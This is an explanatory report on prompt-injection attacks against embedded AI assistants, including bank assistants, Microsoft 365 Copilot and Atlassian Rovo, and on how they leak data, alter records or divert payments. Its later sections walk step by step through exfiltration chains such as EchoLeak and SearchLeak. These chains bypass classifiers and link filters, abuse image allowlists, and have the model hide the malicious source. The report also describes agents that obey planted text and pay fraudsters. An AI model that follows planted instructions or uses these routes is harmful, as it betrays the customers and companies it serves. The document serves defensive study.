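# Attacks that use a system's own AI component to steal data, alter records and divert payments

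## What an embedded AI component can reach, and who attacks it

An embedded AI component is a language model that a company has built into a larger system, with access to that system's data, tools or accounts. A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Mail services use embedded components to summarise messages, help desks use them to answer customers, and banks now use them to explain a customer's spending and set up payments. A component that chooses and carries out actions over several steps is called an agent.

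This access makes the component both useful and worth attacking. An attacker who can get it to read their text may be able to make it hand over confidential data, change a record or send money, using permissions the attacker never had. Most of these attacks rely on prompt injection, a term from 2022 for planting text that a language model then treats as instructions. The software security group OWASP ranks it as the number one attack for developers of language-model applications to consider, according to David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

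Stealing the model itself is a separate crime. An attacker might query a model many times and work out its parameters from the answers, which *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) calls model extraction. Criminals who use their own AI, for example to write phishing emails, are also a separate subject, because they don't turn someone else's AI component against its owner.

### The parts of a bank's assistant

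Starling, a British app-based bank, launched an assistant for its customers on 20 March 2026. According to Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026), customers who opt in can ask how many direct debits leave their account each month or look into past payments to a given payee. The assistant can also set up automatic transfers into savings pots, called Spaces, and organise bill payments. Faridi's *UK's Digital Bank Starling Launches AI Tools To Improve Financial Management* (2026) reports that in August the bank added a set of "smart tools" to the assistant for personal and business accounts and planned to release more every week.

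Assistants like this one have the same basic parts. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes most of them and the risk that comes with each.

The model, which at Starling is Google's Gemini, sits in the middle of the system. A model only turns text into more text, so on its own it holds no customer's balance and cannot pay anyone. It can reach anything else only through the parts around it.

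The context is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer: the bank's standing instructions, the customer's question, any records the system has fetched, and the results of earlier steps. The model receives all of this as a single run of tokens, so a rule from the bank and a sentence from a stranger arrive in the same form. Díaz and colleagues write that current language models do not rigorously separate the trusted parts from the untrusted parts.

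Text written by strangers reaches the model through retrieval, the step that fetches documents or records and places them in the context. A bank assistant might retrieve recent transactions, help pages or a bill that the customer has uploaded. Much of this material comes from outside the bank. For example, anyone who knows a customer's account details can usually send them a very small payment and write its reference line.

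Tools are the functions that the model can call. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment in which researchers try to hijack agents working on simulated accounts, includes a bank with 11 tools, 16 tasks for an honest user and 9 goals for an attacker. One of the honest tasks is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one of the attacker's goals is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The agent has to read the bill to pay it, so whoever wrote the bill can put text into the model's context. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) lists functions from the same simulated bank. Some read the account number, the balance, the customer's name and address, recent and scheduled transactions, and files. Others make changes by sending money, scheduling a payment or updating a scheduled one.

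The model calls these functions by writing a request, which ordinary software around the model carries out. A payment request, for example, contains the name of the payment function, a recipient, an amount, a subject line and a date. The request is well-formed whether the customer wanted the payment or a line in a bill prompted it, so the software cannot distinguish the two unless somebody has built in a further check.

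Two assistants that look identical on screen can reach very different amounts of data, depending on the credentials their tools use. An assistant that uses the customer's own login can reach only that customer's accounts. If it instead uses a service account that can query the whole customer database, it can reach everyone's accounts, and only the code between the assistant and the database keeps one customer's data from another.

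Memory consists of notes, such as a customer's savings goal, that the component stores in one session and reads in later ones. Díaz and colleagues warn that a component may summarise a malicious document and store part of it as a "fact", which affects later, unrelated conversations.

An AI component with no tool for sending anything can still leak data through the app's display. The app turns the model's output into formatted text, links and pictures, and may fetch a web address to show a picture. If that address has confidential data written into it, the owner of the web server receives the data.

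### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of problem long before language models. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

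The compiler had permission to write to that file, but the user did not. Hardy argues that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to state which one it was using for a given action. He points out that the code for writing the output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff later added the licence. His remedy was the capability, an object that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it, and the compiler would not need to judge whether the user was allowed to.

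The bank assistant fits the pattern closely. The person who writes a payment reference has no access to the customer's account, but the assistant that reads it has extensive access. If the assistant acts on the reference, the payment system checks the assistant's permission, which is valid.

Hardy's compiler mixed up two kinds of authority, which programmers could keep apart by redesigning the system. A language model can also treat the material it is working on as a command, whereas the compiler never treated a file name as one. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" for this reason, and contrasts it with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database never executes what the visitor typed. A language model has no equivalent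 slot for text that is only data, because internally it only predicts the next token. He concludes that designers should assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

Part of Hardy's cure still applies, because it never depended on the compiler understanding anything. An assistant without permission to pay new recipients cannot pay one, however thoroughly an attacker has misled it. David C also recommends fixed limits, set outside the model, on what the system can do.

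### Who attacks, and from where

In direct prompt injection, an attacker types instructions to the component. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the component reads while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who uses hidden text in a CV to tell the model in a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it for interview.

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "prompt injection". Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined the term for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context. He wants to keep it separate from jailbreaking, where a user talks a model into saying something its maker forbids. Kiribuchi and colleagues, at Japan's AI Safety Institute, count both as prompt injection because the technique is often the same. Willison argues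 that developers who take the term to mean jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as a matter of embarrassing output and ignore a flaw that exposes their users' data.

For a bank, the attacker's position matters more than the label. An attacker may be a user with a genuine account who types to the assistant directly and tries to get something the account does not entitle them to, such as another customer's balance or a refund they are not owed. Whether this can work depends heavily on the credentials the assistant's tools use.

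An outsider has no login, so they write something that the component will later read (an email, an invoice, a payment reference) and wait for a customer to ask an innocent question. This is the purest case of the confused deputy. The outsider never sees the component's reply, so they need another way to get the data out.

The intruder has stolen a customer's or employee's password, or a session token, the string an app presents after login in place of the password. The intruder doesn't need to trick the model, because the assistant does what it would do for the rightful owner. It can also save the intruder a lot of searching through menus and old messages. Attackers can combine positions. For example, an intruder in one employee's mailbox can send colleagues messages for their assistants to read.

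All of these attackers want one or more of three things: to read data, to alter it, or to move money. Kiribuchi and colleagues list leakage and corruption of internal data as separate impacts of prompt injection. Díaz and colleagues divide the field into "sensitive data disclosure" and "rogue actions", and the second covers both falsified records and fraudulent payments. Moving money is a separate category here because a company that notices a falsified record can often restore the old version, but it may never recover a payment. The categories can still overlap, as when an attacker changes the recipient of a scheduled rent payment, which alters a record immediately and moves money later.

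### The lethal trifecta, and what it leaves out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the best-known rule of thumb for spotting a dangerous component. The three capabilities are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate with the outside. If a component has all three, he argues, an attacker can plant instructions that make it collect private data and send it out. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) applied the rule to EchoLeak, a since-fixed flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email trigger a leak of private data.

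He framed the rule as a warning about data theft, and it fits the outsider best. A dishonest user or an intruder reads the stolen data in the chat window and needs no other way to get it out. The rule also does not cover altering records or diverting payments, because neither requires the attacker to get any data out.

| What an outsider wants | Hostile text in the context | Access to private data | A way to send data out | A tool that writes or pays |
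|---|---|---|---|---|
| To read confidential data | needed | needed | needed | not needed |
| To alter a record | needed | not needed | not needed | needed |
| To move money | needed | not needed | not needed | needed |

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had shown data theft of this kind, and says vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. That repair is reasonable for a mail assistant that only reads, but in a bank assistant it would leave the payment tool as exposed as before. It might not stop the leak either, since the payment function in *AgentDojo*'s simulated bank takes a free-text subject line, which could carry data to the attacker in a one-penny transfer.

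### How much the component may do alone

How much damage a deceived component can do with money depends on how often a person has to agree. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security in agentic commerce (buying, selling and paying by AI agents), distinguish four levels of autonomy in financial operations:

- Level 0, advisory: the agent analyses data and makes recommendations, and people take every action.
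- Level 1, supervised: the agent can propose transactions and execute pre-approved types within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions.
- Level 2, delegated: the agent executes a broad range of transactions on its own within a policy, and people review them periodically.
- Level 3, fully autonomous: the agent manages a portfolio or a financial operation with no human oversight of single transactions, and people set only goals and constraints.

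Starling's assistant, which carries out specific banking tasks at a customer's request, seems closest to Level 1. Large American banks keep other companies' agents below that level. In one week of October 2026, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said that outside agents cannot move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Meta's agent, Muse, dozens of times a week. The same banks let authorised connectors read balances.

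Mao and colleagues concentrate on Levels 2 and 3, where they see risks that supervised agents do not pose. That emphasis makes sense for theft of money, but the scale is a poor guide to theft of data. An agent at Level 0 may read every transaction in an account, including text written by a stranger, and display a picture from the web, which completes the trifecta without making a payment. Level 0 can also lead to a loss of money, because the customer may make a fraudulent payment by hand if hostile text has shaped the agent's recommendation.

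## How an attacker's text becomes an instruction

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, April 2026) describes how a bank transfer of €0.02 made Bunq's AI assistant show a customer a false message. Bunq is Europe's second-largest digital bank, with more than 20 million customers. The transfer was part of a controlled demonstration by the two security researchers' company, Blue41, which sells security for AI agents and so benefits when banks worry about such attacks.

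### The Bunq case

The attacker's only action was to send the transfer with instructions for the assistant in its description field. The transfer then appeared in the customer's history like any other payment.

Later the customer opened the banking app and made a routine request, such as to see recent transactions. The software around the model fetched the transaction records, including the attacker's, and placed them in the model's context. The model followed the instructions in the attacker's transaction description and replied with a request to log in again, presented as a genuine message from the bank.

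This is a form of spear-phishing, which uses a fraudulent message tailored to one person. Customers can learn to check the sender of a suspicious email, but this message appeared inside the bank's own app, in answer to a question the customer had just asked, and could mention the customer's real transactions. The attack needed no tool for making payments or sending data out, because a customer who believed the message would hand over the login details.

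Bunq already had guardrails, which are filters that look for hostile text. In Blue41's tests, they flagged a crude injection with high confidence. The successful injection avoided the familiar phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions, and its wording resembled ordinary transaction data. The description looked harmless on its own and became dangerous only after the assistant had retrieved it and written an answer in the bank's name. A filter that reads one description at a time does not check those later steps.

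A stricter filter that blocked every instruction would block a lot of honest text, because people often write instructions to each other in payment references and invoices. A landlord may ask a tenant to confirm receipt, and a supplier may ask for payment to a new account. David C also warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

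Blue41 and Bunq discussed fixing the flaw by showing the assistant fewer transaction fields written by outsiders, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting the links it can display, and monitoring its answers for anomalies. Vissers and Van hamme say they and the bank then confirmed that Bunq's changes had resolved the flaw.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

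When the Bunq customer asked about recent transactions, the attacker's sentences reached the model in the same sequence of tokens as the bank's standing instructions. If a sentence in a payment description makes a login request the likely continuation, the model writes one. The model doesn't check who wrote the sentence or whether that person is allowed to give it instructions.

Developers can put markers around retrieved text to label it as data, and they can train the model to give that text less weight. These measures help, and David C cites work at Microsoft in which marking the data sections made injection harder. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark, and the model has only learned a tendency to treat marked text as data, which an unusual piece of text may overcome.

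Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and text apart. SQL is the language many programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types the punctuation that ends a piece of text, followed by a second command, can get the database to run that command too. With a parameterised query, the website first sends the command with an empty slot, then sends the visitor's text separately to fill it. The database has already interpreted the command, so it treats anything in the slot as a value to search for, even if it looks like SQL.

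That protection holds for every possible input. David C argues in his post for the National Cyber Security Centre that language models have no equivalent. Detecting attacks, training models to prefer the operator's instructions and labelling data all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the model lacks. He concludes that companies should plan for the remaining risk, and should not use a language model where they cannot tolerate it.

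These attacks are also hard to prevent because an assistant cannot do its job unless outside text influences its actions. A legitimate database query never needs a visitor's surname to decide which command to run, but an assistant that pays a bill has to take the amount and the recipient from the bill. A rule that retrieved text may never affect an action would therefore block legitimate payments as well as fraudulent ones.

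David C's argument is about how current models work, and he presents it as a strong likelihood, not as proof that a fix is impossible. Newer models resist far more attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser test scenarios. That is a strong result, but it covers only the attacks in the test, whereas a parameterised query also protects against attacks nobody has tried.

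### From the user's own prompt to a stranger's text

In the first months after prompt injection became known, people mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and drew attention to attackers other than the user. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's GPT-4-based Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on test applications of their own. In one demonstration, Bing Chat read a web page open in the user's browser and followed text on it that the user could not see.

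Greshake and colleagues compared retrieving untrusted text to running a stranger's program. The comparison is useful, but writing an injection takes less skill than writing a program. They observed that attackers might only have to state a goal, because the model can work out the steps. A criminal who wants a bank's assistant to produce a convincing message doesn't need to know how the bank's app is built or which records will be in the assistant's context.

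An attacker can reach the context by several routes, and the main difference between them is who can write there.

- Web pages are open to anyone with a site, and often to anyone who can post a comment. The text may be invisible on screen, for example white on a white background. Greshake and colleagues also warned that attackers could promote a hostile page in search results so that more assistants find it.
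- Mail and calendar invitations require only the target's address. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, reports a laboratory test in which hidden text in a message took over an unprotected email summariser. Some calendars add an invitation before its recipient has accepted it.
- Shared documents include attachments, uploaded invoices, code from public repositories, and notes that staff keep about customers. A customer's complaint can reach the context this way if an employee copies it into a support record.
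- Payment references and merchant names are short, but an attacker can place one in a chosen person's account for the price of a transfer.
- Tool descriptions tell the model what each tool does and how to call it. The software usually loads them into the context before the user asks anything. If a company connects a tool made by someone else, the tool's maker can write text that the model reads alongside the company's own instructions.
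- Messages from other agents carry the effects of a deception further. One agent's output becomes the next agent's input, and the second agent may trust it as the work of a colleague.

Greshake and colleagues described how an injection could spread like a computer worm when an email assistant reads a hostile message and sends copies of it to the user's contacts. They also noted that users sometimes deliver the text themselves by pasting a passage from a website into a chatbot.

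### Attack success rate and repeated tries

Researchers measure these attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test that reach the attacker's goal. Some testers instead measure the share of goals an attacker reaches within a fixed number of tries. The two figures can differ greatly for the same model and attack.

If every try has the same chance p of success, and no try affects another, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a 1% chance per try, an attacker fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and warn that it may not hold when attackers adapt or targets differ in difficulty.

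In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which includes a test of five attacks on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. CAISI tried each attack 25 times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for a newer model on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan.

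| Model tested | Success after one try | Number of tries | Expected if tries were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured figures are lower mainly because some targets are much harder than others. If an attack succeeds 10% of the time on one of ten tasks and never on the other nine, its average success rate is 1%. After 100 tries at each task, the attacker has almost certainly achieved the first and none of the others, so the success rate is about 10%, far below the 63% the simple formula gives.

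*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) includes this variation in the calculation. It treats each target's unknown success probability, θ, as a draw from a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The overall chance of success within N tries is then the average of 1 − (1 − θ)^N across the targets. This average never exceeds the simple formula's figure, and the gap is widest when a few easy targets account for most of the successes.

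Attacks succeed more often when attackers learn from their failures. CAISI's strongest existing attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time in a simulated office. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks its designers had not used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking systems. An attacker may therefore be able to develop an attack on one system and use it on another.

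A fraudster sending two-cent transfers could benefit from repeated attempts. A hundred transfers cost €2, plus any fees. The fraudster cannot see the assistant's replies to a victim, but could open an account at the same bank, send transfers to it, and refine the text by watching how the assistant responds. Repetition also gives the bank more chances to notice the attack, particularly if the same odd description appears in thousands of accounts.

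An attack's success rate also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical desktop without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. A bank that knows only the model's name cannot tell which of these figures is closest to its own risk.

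Measured success rates also depend on how testers judge success. Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks that translate a forbidden request into a less common language. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase, but 2.7% when another model judged whether the answer was useful. In many of the supposed successes, the model only translated the request back into English. Tests on payment agents are easier to score, because the tester can check whether the money left the account.

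An assistant that has resisted many injection attempts may still be vulnerable. Willison (2026) discusses one that withstood 6,000 attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate would be below roughly 0.05%, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.05%, an attacker who reached 20,000 customers could still expect about ten successes. Willison's more basic objection is that the failed attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated method would fail. He still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

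### How common planted instructions are

Two large studies have searched the public web for planted instructions. Both used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in monthly web archives of 2 to 3 billion pages each. Its researchers looked for familiar injection phrases, had its Gemini model classify the results, and then checked them by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to get assistants to recommend a business, and text meant to keep AI agents away from a site. A small number were written to steal data or delete files, but Google judged these unsophisticated and thought many were experiments by individual site owners.

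Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no count for either month, so the increase could be from a very small base.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 known injection phrases and variants, then reviewed the matches to remove articles and code examples that only quoted them. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Censys and Shodan, two search services that scan internet-connected machines, supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387. About 70% of the total were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in a page's code or the technical headers a server sends with it.

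Most of this text came from site operators trying to influence how AI systems use their sites. They wrote about 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. The largest group, 8,894 across all three sources, was meant to disrupt the AI reader, typically by telling it to produce nonsense. Thousands of others were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, or to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to obtain secrets or a system's hidden instructions. The writers also copied each other heavily, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all cases.

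Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, giving each model the page in four formats and asking for a summary. Models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes clues that some of the text was hidden. Fewer injections succeeded when models received the full page code, partly because the pages were too long for some models to process. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it. None of the models had tools to use, so the results are weak evidence of how often an agent would make a payment.

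Both searches depended on known phrases, so they would probably have missed the text in the Bunq transfer, which avoided such phrases. They also could not cover mailboxes, payment histories or company documents. Their counts are a reasonable guide to crude injections on public pages, but a careful criminal attacking a bank has little reason to put the text on a public page that Common Crawl might collect.

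Some public web pages contain instructions to send money. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten live pages found in early 2026 by Forcepoint, a security company that sells protection against such pages. One contained instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal, with a payment link and the steps to complete the transfer. Another directed AI agents to a donation page that used the payment company Stripe. Sewani infers from the exact amount and steps that the PayPal text was ready for use in a real attack. He may be right, but he reports no completed payment, and other pages in the collection contained instructions to write a poem about corn or mention cows repeatedly.

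*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security vendor Zscaler, describes a campaign with clearer criminal intent. A site posed as software documentation and told AI agents to buy a fake $3 licence. Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent that had browsing and payment tools, no spending limit and no real money, and four of them paid. The criminals' cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but these were for larger amounts, so they may have come from earlier frauds.

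Criminals have also aimed injections at systems that check advertisements. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page containing 24 attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a real review system.

In August 2026, press reports such as *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals building tools for indirect prompt injection. The original research is *Notes from Underground*, by Proofpoint, an email security company that monitors closed criminal forums. Proofpoint found sellers advertising programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, at prices from about $150 a month. One sample PDF contained an instruction for the reader's AI to send all spreadsheet files to an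 outside address, though Proofpoint doubted that an agent would process the text where the seller had put it. Proofpoint described the tools as experimental and said that most criminals continue to target people because that still works well.

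## How confidential data is read and carried out

An outsider who wants confidential data has to get the AI component to access it, and then get the data sent somewhere the outsider can read it. Companies often make the first step easy by letting more employees than necessary open confidential files. They don't notice the problem because employees who never came across those files did no harm.

### What the assistant can reach

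Workplace assistants usually search with their user's permissions. To answer a question, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, according to Itay Ravia, whose team at Aim Security discovered the EchoLeak flaw. Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, searches Jira, which tracks tasks and support tickets, and Confluence, which holds internal documents. Customers can also connect Rovo to more than 50 other platforms, according to *RovoBlast* (2026) by Varonis, a company that sells data security.

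Permissions are often looser than anyone intended. An employee shares a payroll spreadsheet with the whole company to save time, or a team leaves a project site open after the project ends. People only open files they know about, which used to limit the exposure from over-sharing. An assistant searches by topic, so an attacker can write text that requests salary information without naming a file or folder. A contributor to Atlassian's community forum advises customers to check the permissions in connected products before setting up Rovo, because Rovo relies on them.

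Over-sharing also gives an attacker more people to target. Suppose an attacker emails all 5,000 employees of a company, and each email has a 0.1% chance of making the recipient's AI assistant leak a particular file, provided the recipient can open it. If five employees can open the file, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%. If all 5,000 can open it, the chance is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. Real attempts would not be independent, since a filter that stops one copy of an email may stop them all, but unnecessary permissions still raise the risk.

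The flaws described below did not let attackers exceed a victim's permissions. The Rovo research showed a new way to extract data the victim could already access, but it did not bypass the permission system (The Hacker News, 2026). An attacker who steals a connected app's access token can skip the deception.

Within the user's permissions, some attacks can reach more data than others. EchoLeak could take only what was already in Copilot's context, such as the chat history and the files retrieved for the user's question. In SearchLeak, a later Copilot flaw, the attacker's text started the search, so the attacker could search for any email or indexed file the user could open.

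Varonis advises companies to disconnect integrations they don't use and keep legal, HR and finance records away from Rovo entirely, though those departments then lose the assistant's help with their own documents. Atlassian turns Rovo on by default on its Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. Administrators can block it for individual apps, but The Hacker News notes that on a site with several Jira apps, Rovo's search and chat stay available as long as any of those apps has Rovo enabled.

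### Ways to send data out

Many chat apps display answers written in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks to turn a web address into a link or a picture. An attacker's text can make the model write a picture address that contains confidential data. When the app automatically loads the picture, it sends that data to the attacker's server. Willison describes this as a common way to carry data out, and the security company Checkmarx reports finding it in Microsoft Copilot Chat and Google Gemini.

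The model can also present the same address as a link. The data is then sent only if the user clicks, but the link's visible text can be something ordinary, such as the name of a document. Some messaging apps fetch every link to show a preview, which sends the data without a click. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* describes tests by the security company PromptArmor in which data leaked this way from Microsoft Teams with a Copilot Studio agent and from Slack with certain bots.

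Agents often have a tool that opens web addresses, and an attacker can use this tool without displaying anything to the user. The request usually comes from the vendor's servers, so restrictions on what the user's browser may load do not affect it.

An assistant that can send messages or update tickets can leak data without using a web address. Willison's *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* discusses a demonstration by Cato Networks that used Atlassian's connection to outside AI assistants. An outsider submitted a support ticket containing hostile instructions. When an employee used an AI assistant on the ticket, the assistant followed the instructions with the employee's permissions and copied internal data into the ticket. The outsider could read the data there because the ticket system is designed to show customers the replies to their tickets.

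### How much one web address can carry

Almost every browser and server accepts a web address of 2,000 characters. Base64, a common way to write any data using 64 different characters, carries 6 bits per character, so 2,000 characters can hold 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes. The name of the attacker's server takes up a few dozen of those characters. If a customer's name, account number and balance take 50 bytes, one request to that server can carry about 30 customers' records.

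Attackers may not need to encode stolen data in Base64, because letters and digits can go into a web address as they are, at one character per byte. Varonis's SearchLeak demonstration only replaced the spaces in an email's title with underscores. Base64 is more useful for hiding data from a filter that looks for card numbers or passwords.

The limit on how much data fits in one address matters for bulk theft. Stealing a database of one million 50-byte records would take more than 33,000 requests. A company could notice that many requests, or block them by limiting the number each user can make. But limiting requests would not protect a six-digit login code or an API key (a password that programs use), because either fits in one address.

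Leaking a short link can also expose a large file. In May, Willison (2026) described a flaw in which an agent's messages could contain images that leaked data when the user opened the messages. Microsoft's OneDrive storage service can create download links that work without a further login, so an attacker who obtained one could download the whole file.

### EchoLeak, link by link

Aim Security's researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in January 2025. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) traced the attack from published information and mapped possible defences to each step. They ran no experiments, so their judgements about which defences would have worked are theoretical.

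The attacker only had to send an email. The victim then had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the message. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to click on anything or even open the email.

Many retrieval systems turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then fetch the passages closest to the user's question. An email about one subject would match few questions. Aim's researchers did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked, so they wrote a long email with sections on common office topics, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each. Copilot placed text from this outside email in the same context as the company's internal files. Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack would have failed if Copilot had never used mail from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects.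 However, that rule would also exclude a new customer's email, which an employee might want Copilot to use.

Microsoft had a classifier, a model trained to flag injected instructions before they reached Copilot. Aim's email got past it because the email never mentioned AI and read like a request to its human recipient. A better-trained classifier might have caught this wording, but Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult to detect. Asking the user before adding the outside email to the context would have been more dependable, since this doesn't require the software to recognise an attack.

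Copilot was also supposed to remove links to outside websites from its answers. Its filter caught links in the usual Markdown form, where the address directly follows the link's text, but missed links that use a label to refer to an address written elsewhere. A filter that checked every address in the finished page would have caught both. Reddy and Gujral suggest allowing only a small, safe subset of Markdown and removing links to domains the company has not approved.

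The same gap allowed pictures, which would have leaked the data automatically, but the content security policy on Copilot's web page initially prevented this. The policy listed the domains from which the browser could load pictures, and the attacker's server was not among them, so the browser refused to fetch the picture. The attacker could still show a link and hope the user clicked it. If Copilot had not loaded pictures automatically, the attacker could not have got any further without the user's help.

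The approved list contained more than two dozen entries, most of them Microsoft's own domains. Aim's researchers searched those domains for a service that would fetch any address. They found one in SharePoint, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A preview service in Microsoft Teams required no invitation. The browser requested a picture from Teams, which was on the list, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

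Microsoft could have blocked this last step by taking every service that fetches arbitrary addresses off Copilot's list of allowed addresses. It could also have used an image proxy that fetches only addresses signed by Microsoft's own software, because the model could not produce a valid signature. Reddy and Gujral also say that ordinary lists of allowed addresses stop this step. That seems to overstate their effect, since Copilot's content security policy was already such a list and it included the Teams service.

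The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so that the victim would not see it among Copilot's sources. This worked because the model selected which sources to cite. If the surrounding software had listed every retrieved document, the unfamiliar email would have been on the list.

Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. The repair took until May 2025. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that this was unusually long. He said Microsoft first attempted a fix in April and then found further problems. Aim publicly disclosed the flaw in June.

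Aim's researchers proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where outside text makes a model use internal data that the sender has no right to see. Ravia argues that a more specific name helps engineers develop a more specific defence, as happened with one type of memory error in ordinary software. Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs its own term. The next major Copilot flaw is stronger evidence for reviewing the approved list than for Ravia's case for specific defences.

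### The pattern returns in SearchLeak and Rovo

In June 2026, a year after Aim published EchoLeak, Varonis' *SearchLeak* described another way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker sent the victim a link to Copilot's search page on a genuine Microsoft domain, with instructions in the part of the address meant for a search query. One click opened the page and made Copilot follow the instructions. Copilot received the attacker's text as if the user had typed it, so labelling retrieved text as untrusted would not have helped.

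Copilot then searched the victim's mail and wrote an image URL containing an email's subject line. Microsoft had a control that turned image code into harmless plain text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived and requested the image before the control ran. Cleaning each piece of the answer before displaying it would have stopped the request.

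Microsoft had closed the earlier route through Teams, but the content security policy still allowed Bing's search-by-image feature, which could also fetch outside addresses. Bing's domain had been on the approved list that Aim published in 2025.

SearchLeak's demonstration took the subject line of one email. Services often put login codes there, so an attacker who already had the victim's password could use the code to complete a login.

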